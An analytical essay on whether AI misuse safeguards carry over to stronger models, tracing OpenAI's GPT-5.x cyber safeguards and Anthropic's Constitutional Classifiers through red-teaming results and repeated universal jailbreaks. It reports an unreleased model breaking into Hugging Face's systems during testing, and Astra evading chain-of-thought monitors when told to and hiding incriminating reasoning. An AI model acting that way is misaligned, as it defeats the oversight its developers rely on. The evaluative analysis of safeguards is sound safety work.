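# Whether AI safeguards carry over to more capable models, and when stricter release conditions are needed

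## Safeguards, and what it means for them to carry over to a stronger model

An AI safeguard is any measure that makes misuse by people, or misbehaviour by the model itself, less likely or less harmful. Developers build and test safeguards for a particular model, then release a more capable one some months later. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026), OpenAI predicted that versions of its current cybersecurity safeguards would be sufficient for its upcoming, more powerful models. It also predicted that models trained to be permissive, meaning that they answer sensitive security requests that the general version blocks, would need a more restricted release.

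Such predictions are difficult in cybersecurity because anyone who can find a flaw in a program can either repair it or use it to break in.

### The layers of protection

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a program that would break into a hospital's computers. The first obstacle is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline. Developers give the model examples of refusals to imitate, then reward it for the kinds of answers preferred by people, or by other AI systems applying written principles. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says in its report on safeguards that this training changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. A jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards, can bring that ability back out.

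If the model starts to comply, a classifier may still stop the answer. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads the prompt, the answer or both, and blocks or flags what looks harmful. It may check the prompt before the model starts writing. Classifiers also block some requests they should allow. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, the company's screening of security requests can block legitimate defensive work, and OpenAI turns this screening off for defenders it has approved.

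An activation classifier does the same job using the model's internal activity, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, instead of the text. OpenAI added activation classifiers against cyber misuse with its GPT-5.6 models in mid-2026, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026). *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research papers from January 2026, had already rated them a practical layer of defense that provides a good deal of protection for the resources it uses.

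Developers also monitor accounts over time, because a request can look innocent on its own but not alongside a hundred others from the same account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding what protections a dangerous model needs, lists automated detection of usage patterns, human investigators, bans and contacts with law enforcement. In monitoring accounts, developers assume that some harmful answers will get out and aim to catch the user before the damage reaches an unacceptable scale.

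The last layer is trusted access, under which a developer releases sensitive abilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. If the would-be hospital intruder failed with the ordinary chatbot and applied for a less restricted version, they would have to pass this check. OpenAI opened such a programme for cybersecurity in February 2026 and by April was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI argued that "risk isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user and the level of access.

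Developers stack these layers because none of them catches everything. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the layers both individually and together, because individual tests locate each layer's weak points and tests of the whole stack can expose failures among layers that work well alone.

Models also run inside the company that trains them, often with no outside user involved. Here the main worry is harmful action by the model itself, and some of the usual protection may be missing because models in development may not have finished their safety training, as OpenAI points out in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Two further safeguards matter in this setting, isolation and monitoring. Isolation confines the model to a sandbox, a closed computing environment with little or no access to the internet or other internal systems. Monitoring checks for attempts to escape,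 steal data or disable protections. In the monitoring system that OpenAI described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), activation classifiers run on every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators, which can alert staff. OpenAI said this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

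### Three ways to carry over

"The safeguards carry over" can mean three different things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

A developer may reuse the same safeguard with the new model, as an office might keep its spam filter when it changes mail servers. A classifier that reads only text can be reused this way because it doesn't need access to the internals of the model that wrote the text.

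The developer may also reuse the design but build the component again. A bank that brings its phone app to a second operating system has to rewrite the fingerprint login, even though customers see the same login. Refusal training usually carries over this way. Its effects are stored in the model's parameters, so a newly trained model has to be taught to refuse again. Activation classifiers also have to be rebuilt, because a new model's internal activity is laid out differently and a detector fitted to the old model would read the wrong numbers.

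Reusing the evidence means relying on old test results for the new model. A software team does this when it upgrades its database and skips the load test because the previous version passed.

In its April forecast, OpenAI wrote of "versions" of its safeguards, which fits reuse of the design better than reuse of the identical component. OpenAI goes further in its Preparedness Framework, where it expects that most releases may need few new safeguards, and little new stress-testing, beyond what earlier releases already have. The expectation about stress-testing seems to me the more fragile of the two, because old test results can stop being good evidence when circumstances change, even if the safeguard is as good as it was. Under the framework, OpenAI must still reassess a new or updated release if it could plausibly reach a level of danger that no existing Safeguards Report (the company's file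 on its protections and how well they work) addresses. A major change in release conditions, such as letting users retrain the model, can also put an old report out of date.

Re-running an old test on a new model produces new evidence, unlike reusing the old result. Before releasing Astra, the model that followed GPT-5.6, OpenAI checked that the jailbreaks from its earlier testing still failed. This check covered only old attacks, so OpenAI also needed new red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat the safeguards in order to find their weaknesses).

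Any of these tests may concern coverage or robustness, which people easily confuse. Coverage is the range of requests or actions that a safeguard is meant to stop. Robustness is how well it stops them when someone tries to get past it. For example, a spam filter that handles only English has a gap in coverage. If it also misses any English message with a few deliberate misspellings, it lacks robustness too.

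OpenAI increased both the robustness and the coverage of Astra's safeguards. On the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra was more robust, refusing 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous family. The tests measured only the model's own refusals, on prompts chosen to be difficult, so the remaining 8.5% doesn't estimate how often misuse succeeds in practice. OpenAI also extended coverage by making Astra refuse a wider range of security requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk.

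A safeguard that nobody has bypassed still gives no protection where it isn't applied. In 2026, during internal testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had monitoring at the time but was not running it on that model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

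### When a safeguard is sufficient

Whether a safeguard is sufficient depends on the model it is applied to. OpenAI's procedure reflects this by having an internal Safety Advisory Group consider the model's level of dangerous capability, how harm could occur, the measured effectiveness of the safeguards, and the risk that other developers' models already pose.

An invented example shows how much the model matters. The quantity of interest is

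expected serious harms = attempts × share that get through × share of those that cause serious harm

Suppose people make 10,000 attempts at misuse and 1% get past the safeguards, which gives 100 successes. With the old model, 1% of those successes lead to serious harm, so the expected number of serious harms is 1. The successor is more useful to an attacker, and 10% of successes lead to serious harm. The safeguard still stops 99% of attempts and would get the same results on every old test, but the expected number of serious harms is now 10. To bring it back to 1, the developer must cut the share of attempts that get through from 1% to 0.1%, which reduces the number of successes from 100 to 10.

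The numbers are made up, but a bypass rate of 1% is plausible. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that in Google DeepMind's tests of protections against cyber misuse, known jailbreaks succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method tried.

This calculation ignores detection. Account monitoring may get an attacker banned after the tenth failed attempt, or after a success but before any damage. The calculation also treats attempts as independent, but a universal jailbreak, which works across many different prohibited requests, can turn one success into many. A more capable model may also attract more attackers. If the successor drew 20,000 attempts, the share getting through would have to fall to 0.05%. But defenders use the new model too, and each flaw they repair makes a successful bypass less likely to end in harm. Finally, the calculation gives every serious harm the same weight,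 regardless of its size.

The abilities of the model, the attacker and the defender can all change from one generation of models to the next, and each change may strengthen safeguards in some ways and weaken them in others.

A more capable model can do more damage once someone gets past its safeguards. It can also be better at recognising and refusing disguised requests, as Astra's test results suggest, but it may be harder to monitor. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. The overview also reports that Astra was less likely overall to violate safety restrictions, so a model can be better behaved than its predecessor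 and still be harder to monitor.

Attackers improve even when no new model appears. In April, OpenAI described how elaborate harnesses (software that gives a model tools and steers it through a task) were drawing increasingly strong abilities from existing models by using more computing power on each problem. The Preparedness Framework therefore treats any one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound. But red-teamers also need skill in attack. Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI's automated red-teaming found universal jailbreaks, and the company extended its safeguards to cover them.

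Defenders can also delegate work to stronger models. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, and sees this as the way for safeguards to keep pace with ability. It has already used its strongest models to attack its own isolation. Intruders could use the same tools if they obtained them, so OpenAI wants tighter control over its permissive models. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company calls the present a "defender's window" and warns that the advantage may be temporary. I know of no general argument that settles the overall effect of these changes.

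### Capability thresholds

Most large AI developers decide when to strengthen their safeguards by using capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company's own policy requires more protection. The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage process. The developer first tests whether a model crosses a threshold. If it does, the developer applies safeguards, measures how well they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

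OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each field it tracks. Both concern severe harm, which the company defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It can do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

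A model is Critical if, equipped with tools and without human intervention, it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new strategies of attack against well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High ability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical ability could open new ones.

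The ratings are meant to describe what an attacker could get out of the model, so OpenAI tests the abilities of a version that rarely refuses. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model rated High. If the rating is Critical, it must also have them during development, and the 2025 framework additionally required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

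A model rated Critical can still be released. OpenAI gave Astra the first Critical rating on 1 September 2026 and released it broadly two days later, with added protections and restrictions on its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. By then the company had announced that it would revise the framework.

Because the scale has only two thresholds, a model can be much more dangerous than its predecessor and keep the same rating. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, then gave the same rating to GPT-5.4 and later to all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In the invented example, the rise from 1 expected harm to 10 could happen entirely within High.

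## OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6

### The forecast and how it could fail

On 14 April 2026, OpenAI judged that "the class of safeguards in use today" reduced cyber risk enough to support broad release of the models it already offered. It expected "versions of these safeguards" to be sufficient for upcoming, more powerful models. In the long term, it expected to need "more expansive defenses", because future models would quickly surpass even the best specialised models of that spring. Permissive models were an exception and needed tighter release conditions from the start.

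GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are fair tests of OpenAI's prediction about "upcoming" models. OpenAI didn't say where "upcoming" ends and the long term begins, but it was preparing for more capable models "over the next few months". GPT-5.5 followed nine days later, and GPT-5.6 was broadly available by July.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, safeguards are sufficient when they sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides whether they do. The forecast is therefore partly a prediction about OpenAI's own decisions, which makes it easier to fulfil. It would clearly fail if someone got past the safeguards of a generally available model and caused severe harm. It would also fail if OpenAI concluded before a launch that safeguards of this kind could not support broad release. The result would be less clear if outside testers repeatedly got past the safeguards with little effort and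 could still use the model's dangerous abilities in full. Even if no harm followed, the safeguards could not be given much credit for that.

The word "versions" is broad. A filter retrained on new examples is a version of the old filter, and so is one with a stricter threshold or a longer list of forbidden topics. It is less clear whether a detector that reads a different kind of signal is a version. If it counts merely because it is a classifier, and OpenAI had classifiers in April, then almost any future protection will count too and the forecast can't be wrong on this point. A more useful reading is that the April layers stay in place, rebuilt or retuned for each model, and continue to provide most of the protection.

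### The safeguards in place by April 2026

OpenAI began safety training aimed specifically at cyber misuse with GPT-5.2, in late 2025. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*, the programming version, GPT-5.2-Codex, was very capable in cybersecurity but did not reach the High threshold. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had High ability, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's main security tests. On two of the tests, the model was little better than GPT-5.2-Codex. On the third, Cyber Range, where a model must carry out a multi-step operation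 in an emulated network, the success rate rose from 53% to 80%.

In response to the rating, OpenAI introduced four layers of safeguards that it has used ever since: refusal training; an automated monitor of prompts, answers and tool use; account enforcement against repeated suspicious behaviour; and trusted access. The refusal training still allowed the model to help with most work that could serve either attack or defence.

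The monitor had two tiers. A fast topic classifier checked whether a conversation concerned cybersecurity. If it did, a slower AI system called the safety reasoner compared the content with OpenAI's list of dangerous activities. OpenAI modelled this arrangement on the biology controls it had built for its ChatGPT agent in 2025.

OpenAI tested the safety reasoner on difficult examples, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. Its recall, the share of dangerous items it caught, was 77.8% for user prompts and 88.8% for the model's answers. Its precision, the share of flagged items that were dangerous, was only 37.1% for prompts and 24.1% for answers, so about three in four flagged answers were false alarms. OpenAI accepted these false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous items, but acknowledged that they could delay the discovery of real attackers by adding to the material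 that needs review.

At this stage, when the monitor gave a warning, the system often switched to a weaker model instead of blocking the answer. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for users of its programming tool, the system sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2.

OpenAI also paid human red-teamers to test the safety reasoner. In one campaign, testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six complete ones and 14 partial ones. The average of about 229 hours per complete jailbreak is misleading because the more skilled groups succeeded faster. In another campaign, testers spent 2,151 hours looking for dangerous content that the reasoner would wrongly allow, and experts confirmed 132 cases. OpenAI decided that the universal jailbreaks did not justify holding back the release and promised to fix them.

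OpenAI also reused the evidence from these campaigns for GPT-5.3-Codex, although the testers had attacked the reasoner while it was monitoring GPT-5.2-Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI noted that the newer model could change some results, "but likely not significantly". That assumption is reasonable for a monitor that reads text, but it would be a poor one for the whole safeguard stack.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested the new model with the reasoner switched on. Its testers developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours of manual work. With up to 200 attempts per request, the jailbreak succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited requests that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI considered the remaining risk acceptable because universal jailbreaks would be hard to find, it could fix the ones that became public, and it had account enforcement. That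 enforcement might well flag someone making 200 attempts on the real service.

With GPT-5.4 Thinking, its next High model, OpenAI kept the threat model (its account of who might attack and how), the list of dangerous activities, the two-tier monitor and the trusted access programme. It stopped sending suspicious users to a weaker model and started blocking individual messages for users outside trusted access whose data it had agreed not to store, since it would have little to investigate afterwards. For other traffic, it still relied on monitoring and later action against accounts.

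GPT-5.4 scored 73% on Cyber Range, lower than GPT-5.3-Codex, but it solved 5 of 11 long attack scenarios set by Irregular, a security company, while GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. OpenAI made its forecast while this safeguard stack was in use.

### Wider coverage for GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, nine days after making the forecast. The company must already have known a great deal about the model when it made the forecast, so this release was an easy test.

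According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model was more capable at cybersecurity than earlier models, and OpenAI responded mainly by extending what its safeguards covered. It placed extra restrictions on searching for software flaws at scale with AI agents and on chaining several flaws together into an attack. Both activities are useful to defenders, so OpenAI kept them available through trusted access. The topic classifier and the safety reasoner kept their previous roles. For business customers with a lot of security work, OpenAI arranged either to retain conversations that were flagged as severely risky or to exchange information about threats.

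OpenAI reused the design of its safeguards and widened their coverage, but the results on robustness were less reassuring. With six hours of expert work, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak that drew prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the Institute could not check whether the final fix worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. The launch configuration did block every serious cyber jailbreak that OpenAI had verified from other outside red-teamers' campaigns. This shows that OpenAI could fix specific vulnerabilities, but not that the next expert would need more than six hours to find a new jailbreak. OpenAI nevertheless judged the safeguards sufficient.

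### The GPT-5.6 monitor, step by step

The GPT-5.6 family has three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra is cheaper, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI treated all three as High but gave them different safeguards.

Suppose a user asks Sol to help build an attack on a company's network, and disguises the request well enough that Sol starts to answer. The following then happens:

1. While Sol is generating its answer, activation classifiers read its internal activity. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on its way to the user.
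2. A separate check determines whether the content is in fact harmful. If it is, the system blocks the answer. If not, the text starts flowing again. OpenAI uses this pause in higher-risk situations and passes worrying conversations on to the safety reasoner.
3. Topic classifiers scan the messages in every conversation, whether or not there was a pause. They determine only whether the subject is cybersecurity or dangerous biology and chemistry. Sol and Terra have two kinds, one reading internal activity and one reading text. A flag from either sends the content onward.
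4. The safety reasoner decides which category of danger, if any, the content belongs to, and blocks whatever OpenAI's policy counts as high-risk.
5. Flags can accumulate against the account and lead to a review, tighter restrictions or a ban.

The topic check should clear a question about pasta without sending it to the safety reasoner. A network administrator's question about a suspicious file would probably reach the safety reasoner, which should allow it.

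Comparing this with the earlier models shows how much OpenAI had to build again:

| Part | For GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Two-tier monitor | Same design, now common to cybersecurity and biology |
| Account enforcement and trusted access | Same design, with new account-security requirements for individuals |
| Refusal training | New training for the new models |
| Text-based topic classifiers | Updated version of those for GPT-5.5 and earlier models, in use on all three models |
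| Safety reasoner | Same role, with performance comparable to GPT-5.5 |
| Activation classifiers | New, with separate training for Sol and for Terra; Luna has none |
| Pause in the middle of an answer | New |

OpenAI had to train the activation classifiers separately even for two models in the same family. The text classifiers were easier to carry over but still needed an update. Almost everything in the table reuses a design, and it is hard to find a component that OpenAI carried over unchanged.

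Activation classifiers are the hardest of the newer safeguards to describe as "versions" of the April ones. They have the same purpose as the April monitor and feed into the same safety reasoner, but they use a signal that the earlier monitor did not. Under the middle reading of the forecast, which requires the April layers to still provide most of the protection, the classifiers are a substantial addition. It is unclear how much of the protection now comes from them, because the main published results are for all the safeguards combined.

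### What OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 measured

OpenAI reported that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. This doesn't mean that ten times fewer attacks succeed, since a system can also block more by covering more subjects or by wrongly blocking more legitimate requests. OpenAI called its approach conservative and admitted that it causes friction for legitimate users. Those users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, which brings back as an option the fallback that GPT-5.3-Codex applied automatically.

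The refusal scores concern the model alone, without any monitor. They give the percentage of answers that complied with OpenAI's safety policy on deliberately difficult prompts, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of harmless biology requests that the model did not wrongly refuse. OpenAI published these comparisons with GPT-5.6:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
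|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, prompts from real use | – | 95.2 | 96.4 | 92.8 | 98.1 |
| Cyber, synthetic prompts | – | 97.0 | 97.3 | 97.5 | 99.8 |
| Biology, severe danger | 90.0 | – | 96.1 | 95.8 | 94.3 |
| Biology, dual use | 92.1 | – | 95.5 | 92.6 | 91.1 |
| Biology, harmless requests | 84.8 | – | 69.6 | 91.7 | 98.9 |

On cyber prompts from real use, 7.2% of GPT-5.5's answers were unsafe, a higher share than for either of its two predecessors. Sol had the lowest share of the four models, at 1.9%.

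In biology, by contrast, the safeguards weakened slightly even though OpenAI repeated the refusal training. Unsafe answers to the most dangerous requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%, which OpenAI acknowledged as a slight regression. At the same time, wrongful refusals of harmless biology requests fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. The model probably became more willing to discuss biology in general, and so gave a few more dangerous answers along with the useful ones.

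A model can do well on these tests and still be easy to jailbreak, because the tests don't focus on attackers who keep adapting. On a separate test in which simulated attackers probed and escalated over a whole conversation, OpenAI found Sol about as robust as GPT-5.5. Sol's low score on the cyber jailbreak tests that OpenAI later used for Astra also suggests that the model itself was still easy to jailbreak. GPT-5.6's improvement against determined attackers therefore had to come mostly from the safeguards around the model.

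OpenAI tested the monitor on another set of deliberately difficult cases, some taken from real traffic and some written for the test. The complete system had a recall of 80.6% in cybersecurity and 94.8% in biology, so it missed about one in five of the dangerous cyber examples and one in twenty of the biological ones. Because the cases were chosen to be hard, these miss rates don't represent everyday use. They also aren't comparable with the 77.8% and 88.8% figures for GPT-5.3-Codex, which came from different examples and from the safety reasoner alone. OpenAI's table for GPT-5.6 doesn't include precision, which makes it harder to judge how many of the extra blocks affected innocent users.

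The gap between the two fields may be due more to the subject matter than to differences in effort. Much dangerous security work looks exactly like defensive work until someone uses it against another person's system, and OpenAI deliberately allows a lot of this work.

The most informative test was OpenAI's own search for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, for automated red-teaming. It then tried the best jailbreak it had found on CyberGym, a benchmark of security tasks, and counted how many tasks an attacker could complete.

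With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks normally and 83.0% under the jailbreak. The jailbreak therefore left Sol's ability almost intact, whereas some jailbreaks confuse a model so much that its answers are of little use. With the safeguards on, the attacker at first completed 10% of the tasks, each of which required hundreds of interactions with software tools. After OpenAI added further protections, the rate fell to 0%.

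That 0% applies to one attack, which OpenAI already knew about and had used to guide its repairs. The result is good evidence that OpenAI can fix a vulnerability once it has found it, but doesn't show how many similar ones remain. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model, and says it aims to make finding them take "considerable time and effort".

### The Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6

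Four private red-teaming organisations had access to GPT-5.6 from 3 June and tested it for over a month. OpenAI addressed all their findings before launch.

The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's system in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI, which improved the system and sent it back. The Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round by the time OpenAI published its results in July. Some let the model complete long tasks that involved finding flaws and building exploits. The Institute often needed only hours to develop the jailbreaks, and they did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public offensive security benchmarks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one, but the Institute expected to find similar jailbreaks with more testing.

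The testers had advantages that a criminal would lack. They could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the exact wording of the policy, and they could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A criminal would also risk losing an account with every failure. But a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service could keep trying for months, and could open new accounts to get around a ban. OpenAI had listed returning banned users among the remaining risks of GPT-5.3-Codex.

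The Institute took about ten hours to find a jailbreak in February, six hours in April, and often a matter of hours in July. These times are hard to compare. The 10-hour jailbreak needed many retries and failed on about a fifth of the requests, while the 6-hour one worked on all of them. The access may also have differed, and the testers had more experience each time. Still, the times would probably have grown if the safeguards had become much harder for experts to defeat, and there is no sign that they did. OpenAI had also spent 700,000 GPU hours searching for attacks and made repairs that reduced the success rate of its best one to zero, yet the Institute, a small government body, could still find others.

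### OpenAI's argument from a chain of steps

OpenAI replies that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards obstruct the whole chain. An intruder who wants to disrupt a power station or steal billions from banks must complete dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If every exchange needs its own jailbreak, the results get worse and the attack takes far more effort. The attacker also needs money, equipment and skill that the model doesn't supply.

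The arithmetic behind this is strong when the steps are independent. If the chance of slipping one dangerous step past the monitor is *m*, the chance of slipping *n* steps past it is

*m* × *m* × … × *m* = *m*ⁿ

The monitor missed 19.4% of difficult cyber examples, which gives a rough value for *m*. At that rate, it would miss all of five consecutive steps about 0.03% of the time, and essentially never miss all of a hundred.

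A universal jailbreak breaks the assumption of independence. Whatever fools the monitor at the first step is likely to fool it at the next one as well, and the chance of completing the chain may be not much lower than the chance of completing one step. OpenAI's CyberGym result shows this happening. Before the repairs, its best jailbreak got through hundreds of interactions on 10% of the tasks, which would have been practically impossible if the monitor had had a fresh 80% chance of catching each one. (Many of the interactions were probably innocuous on their own, so the comparison is rough.)

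OpenAI is aware of the problem. It says it worries less about jailbreaks that work on a single task, because an attacker would need them repeatedly, and concentrates on universal ones. But the Institute kept finding universal jailbreaks that survive long tasks. The argument that an attacker must jailbreak the model at each step in a chain therefore applies to a weaker attack than the one testers demonstrated.

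Some barriers to an attack remain after a universal jailbreak. Account enforcement can still detect a pattern across conversations, and a large attack still faces practical obstacles. The models' limited capabilities are another barrier. In OpenAI's tests, Sol and Terra could find flaws and build parts of exploits, but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target without human help.

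This last protection is not a safeguard, and it weakens with each more capable successor. The argument is also less reassuring about smaller crimes. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 improved most at broad but shallow work, potentially at scale against poorly defended targets. An attacker who tries thousands of weak systems needs a shorter chain for each one and can still succeed despite failing often.

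### How well the forecast has held up

The forecast was largely accurate about what OpenAI would build and release. All four safeguard layers from February 2026 were still in place in July, and OpenAI judged them, with additions, sufficient for two more generations of models. GPT-5.6 became broadly available after a limited first release.

The forecast was less accurate if "versions" meant modest updates. Within three months of it, OpenAI had added a new kind of classifier, introduced the mid-answer pause and made its cyber blocking much more aggressive. It chose a conservative setting because it was still strengthening the system against adaptive attackers. OpenAI evidently did not think that lightly retuning the April safeguards would be enough for Sol. All this could generously be called a version of the same safeguards, but then the forecast amounts to little more than a prediction that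 OpenAI would continue to use several layers and improve them.

The evidence that these safeguards were sufficient is stronger for ordinary misuse than for skilled attackers. GPT-5.6 is better than earlier models at refusing plainly malicious requests, and its monitor is stricter. Against experts, OpenAI's own standard was that finding a universal jailbreak should take considerable time and effort, but well-informed specialists needed only a few hours, which is hard to call considerable. There is no evidence yet on whether a real attacker without their inside knowledge would need days or months. A useful test would give equally skilled people only an ordinary account, let OpenAI ban them, and record the time they needed to complete a long offensive task.

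The long-term part of the forecast may have started to apply sooner than its wording suggested, since OpenAI rated Astra as Critical less than five months later.

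## Anthropic's misuse classifiers from Claude Opus 4 to Fable 5.2

OpenAI changed so many safeguard layers between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 that it is hard to tell which of them were effective. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is easier to follow because it has relied on one kind of safeguard since May 2025, classifiers trained from written rules. It used them first against biological weapons and later against cyberattacks. The way Anthropic makes these classifiers has changed fairly little, but it has changed what they block several times, once within two months of a launch.

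### How Constitutional Classifiers are made

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the original method. Developers first write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content to allow and the kinds to block. In Anthropic's example, the constitution allows a recipe for mustard but blocks one for mustard gas. A language model then writes large numbers of example prompts and answers for each kind, and rewrites many of them in other languages or in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers train two classifiers on these examples. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

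Synthetic examples make the rules fairly easy to change. Developers can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain without waiting for real users to ask about a newly forbidden subject.

In the first large test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a Claude model guarded by a prototype classifier system. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get all ten answered. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power, so Anthropic revised it. Against 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the revised version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power required by 23.7%.

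Anthropic then put a version online as a public challenge in February 2025, and a participant found a universal jailbreak within about a week. The earlier 3,000 hours of testing without one showed that such jailbreaks were hard to find but did not rule them out. The same caution applies to the bug-bounty figures Anthropic published for later models.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) fixed a weakness in the first design. The original output classifier judged an answer without the question, so it could miss harmful text that looks innocent on its own. The new classifier uses the whole exchange. To limit the added computation, a probe (a very small activation classifier) screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. The added computation fell to about 1%, and the system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of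 red-teaming, testers found one serious vulnerability, but no attack got answers to all eight target questions in the detail an unguarded model would give.

For a successor, developers can keep the larger classifier, which reads text, but have to train the probe again.

### Why the old biology rules were no longer enough

Anthropic put the classifiers into general use with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could not rule out that the model would help people with a basic technical background make biological or chemical weapons. The classifiers blocked a narrow set of requests related to that danger and allowed most biology requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company has used such classifiers on all its recent frontier models.

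Anthropic released its strongest model for general use on 9 June 2026 as Fable 5, with extra classifiers. It gave a few vetted partners a version without those classifiers, called Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow selection of bioweapons queries was enough, because well-resourced groups might use the model for dangerous research and because models had become better at practical science. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task.

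Misuse by experts is much harder to cover with a list of prohibited requests. A novice who wants a known weapon has to ask for things that can be listed, while a state laboratory can ask questions that look like ordinary virology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives examples of how closely legitimate research can resemble weapons work. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, worked from toxic components of snake venom.

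Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5. When a classifier fired, the system passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the release, Mowshowitz called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad.

The case fits the idea that a safeguard can stay robust while its coverage becomes outdated, because neither of Anthropic's reasons was that attackers had been getting past the old classifier. The narrow classifier could still stop what it was built to stop, but the model could now help with dangerous work that the old rules allowed.

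However, developers measure robustness on particular requests. In the tests of Constitutional Classifiers++, participants tried to get answers to eight target questions. The results provide little evidence of how well a classifier separates a hostile virologist from an honest one. When Anthropic extended the rules to research biology, it therefore needed new evidence of robustness there, even though it had built the classifier in the same way.

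### Narrowing the biology block

Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier, instead of launching with the broad block, would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months. On 7 August, it announced an update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing.

Anthropic repeated the method it had used to build the original classifier. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Users could then ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and clinicians could get more help. The system still sent dual-use requests, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore still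 unusable for professional biology research.

For such a large cut to be acceptable, most of what the first version blocked must have been harmless. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but this is weaker evidence than the 85% figure because it doesn't include a miss rate. A classifier can produce fewer false alarms by distinguishing subjects better or by letting more through, and telling which happened requires counting the dangerous requests it missed.

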